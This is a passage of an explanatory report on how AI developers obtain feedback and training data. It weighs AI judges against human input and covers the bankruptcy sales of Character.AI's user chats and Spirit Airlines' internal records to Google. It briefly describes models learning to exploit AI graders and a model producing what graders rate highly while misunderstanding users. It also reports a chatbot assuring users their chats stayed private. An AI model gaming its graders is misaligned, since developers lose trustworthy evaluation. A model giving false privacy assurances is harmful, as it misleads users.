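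*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote based on research published up to 2025, with papers from 2026. Experts who did not know the source rated the AI proposals close to the human papers for presentation but much lower for their chance of success. An AI judge that gives too much weight to good writing, as some did when they overlooked corrected answers in chats, would miss this difference.

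### What people still have to supply

Developers can replace most human labels while still relying on people for information about what people want. DeepSeek used no human votes for its 66,000 helpfulness pairs, but V3 had already learned from human writing and earlier training data. DeepSeek also prompted V3 to look for answers that were helpful, relevant and concise. Somebody had to decide that these qualities mattered and that a good answer to an ambiguous request might include a question.

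An AI judge's verdict depends only on what the judge learned in training and what it reads at the time. Suppose a hospital's patients keep phoning because its letters mention the waiting time only on the second page. A model could check a million letters for this fault once someone described it. But if nothing in the model's training or instructions mentioned these patients, no number of AI judgments would reveal that they wanted the waiting time first. Simulated patients would not help either, for the same reason Cursor found users hard to simulate.

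In this example, one sentence from a patient replaces thousands of ratings. The hospital needs very little human feedback, but it may have to listen to many patients to find the right piece.

People also want different things. *TIGER* (2026), a project on generating research ideas, collected ratings of 2,000 ideas from each of two PhD researchers and trained a separate reward model for each. A general AI judge might predict the average researcher's ratings well but still get these two researchers' ratings wrong.

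Automatic checks also depend on human work. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites that did not publish their test cases. A model wrote new tests, and DeepSeek kept those that accepted correct solutions and caught errors in faulty ones. People had written the problems, and human contestants had presumably written the solutions, which made the automatic reward reliable by showing which tests worked.

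Someone must also decide what a model should learn and which principles it should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Their proposals and votes were still human feedback, but each vote concerned a general rule and could affect millions of answers.

GPT-6.2 Astra may illustrate what happens when this kind of information is missing. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Most of the reactions he collected were negative. Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". Neither the article nor Altman's comment shows that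 AI feedback caused the problem, but many users would notice it even if the model passed every automatic check.

Developers also need people to check the AI judges, but a few hundred labels can be enough for one kind of task. If a judge agrees with experts 90% of the time, a developer needs about 400 human judgments to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, whether the judge goes on to label 10,000 answers or 10 million. A judge that is reliable on cover letters may be poor on medical advice, so a developer with 50 kinds of task would need about 20,000 human judgments. It would also have to collect new ones when it changed the judge or when the model it was training learned to exploit the judge.

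## The sale of user and business records by Character.AI and Spirit Airlines

A bankrupt company's records may be among the few things it has left to sell. SpaceX got Cursor's data by taking over a healthy company, but a bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors, and a judge must approve what it sells. Two such sales came before US courts in the autumn of 2026. Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, auctioned its whole platform, including users' chats. Spirit Airlines, which had shut down in May, sold its internal emails and other business records to Google for AI training.

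### What Character.AI's records contain

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. The company had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent about two hours a day on the platform, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (TechSpot) reports that many users talk to the same character for weeks or months and that the company stores every exchange.

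The company put nearly all of this up for sale. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) lists assets including the website and apps, the AI models, account information, chats, advertising and analytics data, the brand and nine patents. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chats come with users' IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Some users had discussed self-harm or suicidal thoughts with "therapist" characters.

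It is unclear whether the records include explicit feedback. The app has let users rate a character's reply and swipe through alternative replies until they find one they like. Suppose a user swipes past three versions of a knight's speech and continues the story from the fourth. If Character.AI stored all four, the buyer gets three comparisons, each between the chosen speech and one the user passed over. If it stored only the fourth, the buyer can't tell from the conversation that the user had a choice.

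In either case, the chats contain implicit feedback, such as users telling characters to stop repeating themselves or leaving after two messages. Meta trained models to predict similar reactions to its own AI characters, but found the predictions too biased to use as direct rewards. Character.AI's chats are probably more useful to the platform's buyer than to other developers, because the buyer also gets the models whose replies users were reacting to.

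### The auction and the attorneys general

Character.AI received only one offer, an unusable one, from 28 potential buyers, and its banker said that lawsuits and regulatory problems had deterred bidders, according to Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026). The lawsuits include claims that the company's chatbots pushed children towards suicide and self-harm.

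In November, the company chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The contract named no parent company or investors. Character.AI later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing the bid.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) says the sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The attorneys general pointed out that Character.AI's privacy policy says, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." They also complained that nothing in the contract limited what the buyer could do with the chats. In Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction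 Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), Oregon's attorney general warned that the buyer could resell the chats and would not have to honour users' deletion requests.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.AI valued at over $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI said the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because Smirks and Pangs would keep the service running and users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories.

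The terms also exclude the accounts of users under 18 and their associated data. This addresses one of the attorneys general's main complaints, but it works only where Character.AI knows a user's age. If a 15-year-old registered as a 21-year-old and no age check caught this, the teenager's chats would go to the buyer along with the adults' chats.

The court had not approved the sale by December 5. It had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

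The winning bid covers an app with millions of users, the models and the brand as well as the chats, so it is not a price for the chats alone. If all the cash had been for data from the roughly 19 million US accounts not registered to minors, it would come to about $1.30 per account. The chats may have lowered the bid, because they bring legal risk and the cost of keeping them secure. Disney offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, in a deal that excluded users' chats.

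### When a bankrupt company may sell personal data

In 2000, a bankrupt online toy shop called Toysmart tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. The FTC sued, and in 2005 Congress added a rule for such sales to the Bankruptcy Code. The rule works in four steps:

1. The court looks at the privacy policy that was in force when the company filed for bankruptcy. The rule applies only if the policy prohibited the company from transferring personal information to outsiders.
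2. If it did, the company can still sell the information in a way that is consistent with the policy. For example, many policies forbid ordinary sales of data but allow a transfer to a new owner of the business.
3. If the sale would depart from the policy, the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman. This independent expert advises the judge on the policy, on what consumers might gain or lose, and on ways to reduce the harm, but cannot veto the sale.
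4. The judge holds a hearing and weighs the circumstances. The judge can approve the sale unless someone shows that it would break another law, such as a state privacy law.

Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman. On October 30, the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require one. By November 18, the court had agreed to an independent review of the sale, as Nguyen (2026) announced in *Keeping Kids Safe*.

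The Trustee's office also asked for earlier versions of the policy and how Character.AI had told users about changes, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026). The first step of the test covers only the policy in effect on the filing date, but many users would have written their messages under an older one.

Some users may have relied on what the chatbot told them instead of the privacy policy. Smalley reports that when users asked whether it would share their conversations, it replied, "Not without your explicit permission." A model generated that sentence, so the company can argue it was not part of the policy. But a user wondering whether a chat was private would probably ask the chatbot before reading the policy. The chatbot's answer could therefore support a claim that the company misled people.

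The rule also fits chats poorly. It defines personal information mainly as contact details, account numbers and other facts that could help someone identify or reach a person. This clearly covers a customer's email address but less clearly covers a confession to a fictional therapist, though most people would mind a stranger reading the confession far more.

### What binds the buyer

A buyer must follow its contract, the judge's order and the general law, but it does not automatically inherit the seller's promises. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 contained no commitment to privacy rules after the sale, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). Character.AI made statements in the contract about users' consent and age checks, but these expire when the sale closes. The contract also called for a court order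 that transfers the data without further consent and protects the buyer from claims over earlier chats.

The attorneys general had asked for stronger terms since October. A coalition of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions, but the company's draft contract included none of them, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The exclusion of minors' accounts shows that the terms could still change. The judge can also write conditions into the order approving the sale. Without such conditions, users who want their chats deleted would have to rely on state privacy laws, which vary and often exempt smaller companies.

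The sale of the DNA-testing company 23andMe in 2025 shows that a buyer may accept such limits and still pay a high price. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025) reports that co-founder Anne Wojcicki and her non-profit, TTAM Research Institute, agreed to new limits on the use of customers' data and won with a bid of $305 million. That was nearly $50 million more than the drug company Regeneron had offered. State attorneys general objected to this sale too, but the court approved it in June. TTAM had promised to keep 23andMe's privacy policies and let customers delete their data. Wojcicki also planned to continue the business, so customers' trust was worth more to her than to a buyer who wanted only the data.

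### Google's purchase of Spirit's records

Google won the auction for Spirit's data in August 2026 with a $10 million offer. It planned to use the data to improve its language models and other products, according to Law360's *Google To Pay $10M For Spirit Airlines Data To Help AI Models*. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the records include an estimated 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026) also lists spreadsheets, bookings, frequent-flyer information, transactions and employee data.

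Before Google trains on the records, a company has to deidentify them by removing or replacing details that identify people. *Spirit Airlines data* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google would choose and pay that company under the August terms. The flight attendants' union objected to the sale, and 121 members of Congress criticised it.

Google then agreed to exclude employees' medical records, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. It also promised not to try to reidentify anyone, and agreed that an independent assessor, chosen by Google and the union, must check the cleaned data. The union withdrew its objection on November 9. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17, finding that the procedures for preparing the data complied with data protection law.

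The rule that governs Character.AI's sale would have done little for the flight attendants. It protects people who gave a company their details to get a product or service for personal use, which includes passengers who booked a holiday but not staff who sent emails at work. Attorneys at Patterson Belknap write in Law360's *Data Sale In Spirit Bankruptcy Raises Novel Privacy Risks* that the sale exposes gaps in the Bankruptcy Code's protections, particularly for employees' information. Spirit's staff got better terms because they had a union that could hire lawyers and contest the sale, but workers at a failed start-up usually would not have one.

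### How work records differ from ratings

Spirit's records show people judging and correcting one another's work. Suppose an employee drafts an apology for a cancelled flight and promises a refund within 5 days. A manager replies that refunds can take 20 days, and the employee changes the letter. The emails contain a first attempt, a criticism and a correction, much like a record of a programmer rewriting a line that Cursor proposed.

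But a person wrote the first attempt, so the manager's criticism does not show what Google's models get wrong. A model might never promise a refund in 5 days but might invent a reason for the cancellation, which no Spirit employee did. The emails are therefore not human feedback data in the strict sense, and they can't be on-policy for any model.

Google could still use them to make practice tasks. It could give a model the passenger's complaint, ask for a reply, and grade it with a rubric based on the manager's comment and the final letter. This would give Google some of what laboratories pay experts to write. Google paid $10 million for the written records of an entire airline. At the $121 to $142 an hour that Mercor's customers appear to pay, the same amount would buy between 70,000 and 83,000 hours of work, or roughly 40 people for a year.

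The records need much more work than an expert's rubric, though. The emails and Teams messages cost less than 2 cents each on average, but most probably arrange meetings or pass on information, and someone has to find the ones that contain a judgment. The manager in the example may also have been wrong about the refund. Spirit's employees may have handled complaints well, but the airline failed, so its decisions about routes and fares are doubtful examples to imitate.

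### Why removing names is not enough

Deidentification is a compromise between privacy and usefulness. Google's agreement requires the cleaned data to preserve "referential integrity", meaning that links between records must remain intact. For example, a program might replace a flight attendant's name with the same code in every email, message and spreadsheet. A model can then learn how one person handled a problem from start to finish. But if the messages under that code mention a small crew base, an unusual injury and the date of a wedding, a former colleague could probably identify the person. Arjun Bhatnagar, chief executive of the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever such a dataset is copied, licensed or breached, someone finds a way to connect the data points.

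Even perfect anonymity would not solve the problem of business secrets. In *Customer data for AI use*, Brown (2026) imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI company 20 years of records on equipment failures, with the names and serial numbers removed. The records would still show which combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a breakdown three weeks later. A competitor would gain a lot from knowing this pattern, though little from knowing that one machine broke down on a particular Tuesday.

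Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Spirit can sell its own secrets, and has little to lose by doing so because it no longer competes with other airlines. But its inboxes presumably also contain confidential information from suppliers and partners that are still in business. For example, an engine repair company might have offered Spirit a large discount on the condition that it keep the price secret. Replacing the sales manager's name with a code would not hide the discount. The repair company is not the seller in the bankruptcy, and may not know that its email was part of the sale.

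A model could give others the benefit of such information without revealing the email. If it learned from Spirit's records what repairs usually cost, it might help another airline negotiate a lower price. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak". Such a leak is difficult to prove because the repair company would see only that its customers had become better at bargaining.

### Models that have already trained on the data

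Character.AI's buyer will not get the accounts of users under 18, but it will get the AI models, which the company may have trained on minors' chats. Leaving those chats out of the sale does not change the models' weights. This is a larger gap in the exclusion of minors than false ages. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale of both the data and the models until it knows how the company built the models.

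US regulators have sometimes required a company to destroy a model along with its data. In 2022, the FTC reached a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a diet app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The company had to delete the data and any models or algorithms built from it. The same remedy would be much more expensive for Character.AI, because the buyer needs working models to keep the service running. The creditors would also lose money if users left during a pause in service.

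Google has not yet trained a model on Spirit's records, so the assessor can still catch mistakes. If someone found medical details in the emails after training, Google could delete the emails, but it would have to retrain the model or accept that the model might have learned from them. Brown therefore advises businesses to negotiate what an AI system may learn from their data, as well as who owns the data and when the other side must delete it.

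### The market for work files

Spirit's sale is part of a wider trade in companies' internal files, which WIRED described as a "gold rush" in November 2026. The passage is quoted on the Electronic Privacy Information Center's page for *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. The center, a campaign group, supported the flight attendants in court. Developers want these files because public text contains few examples of ordinary office work from beginning to end. Experts told Smalley that Spirit's messages would help train agents to do professional tasks.

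For sellers, the files are an unexpected source of money. Experts told Law360 that Google's bid could open up a new way to raise money in bankruptcies (*Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns*). Healthy companies, such as banks and law firms, have more reason to refuse to sell because they have clients and secrets to protect. A bankrupt company that has stopped operating no longer has to worry about competitors or keep its staff's goodwill, and its creditors want to be paid.

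Nearly all the data companies say that no personally identifiable information goes into AI models, according to WIRED. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, EPIC's general counsel, replied that it is "not clear that anonymizing can fully get rid of privacy issues". Some of Law360's experts doubted how useful Spirit's data would be if Google had to remove too much from it. In the refund example, without any dates or booking numbers, the records would no longer show whether the passenger was owed a refund, so a model could not learn from them whether the manager's answer was right.

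Developers can also get work files without buying them. Brown reports that technology suppliers increasingly ask business customers to sign contracts that let the supplier use their information to improve products and develop AI. A customer that signs without negotiating may give away the same kind of records that Google bought from Spirit, and its employees would have no court hearing where they could object.
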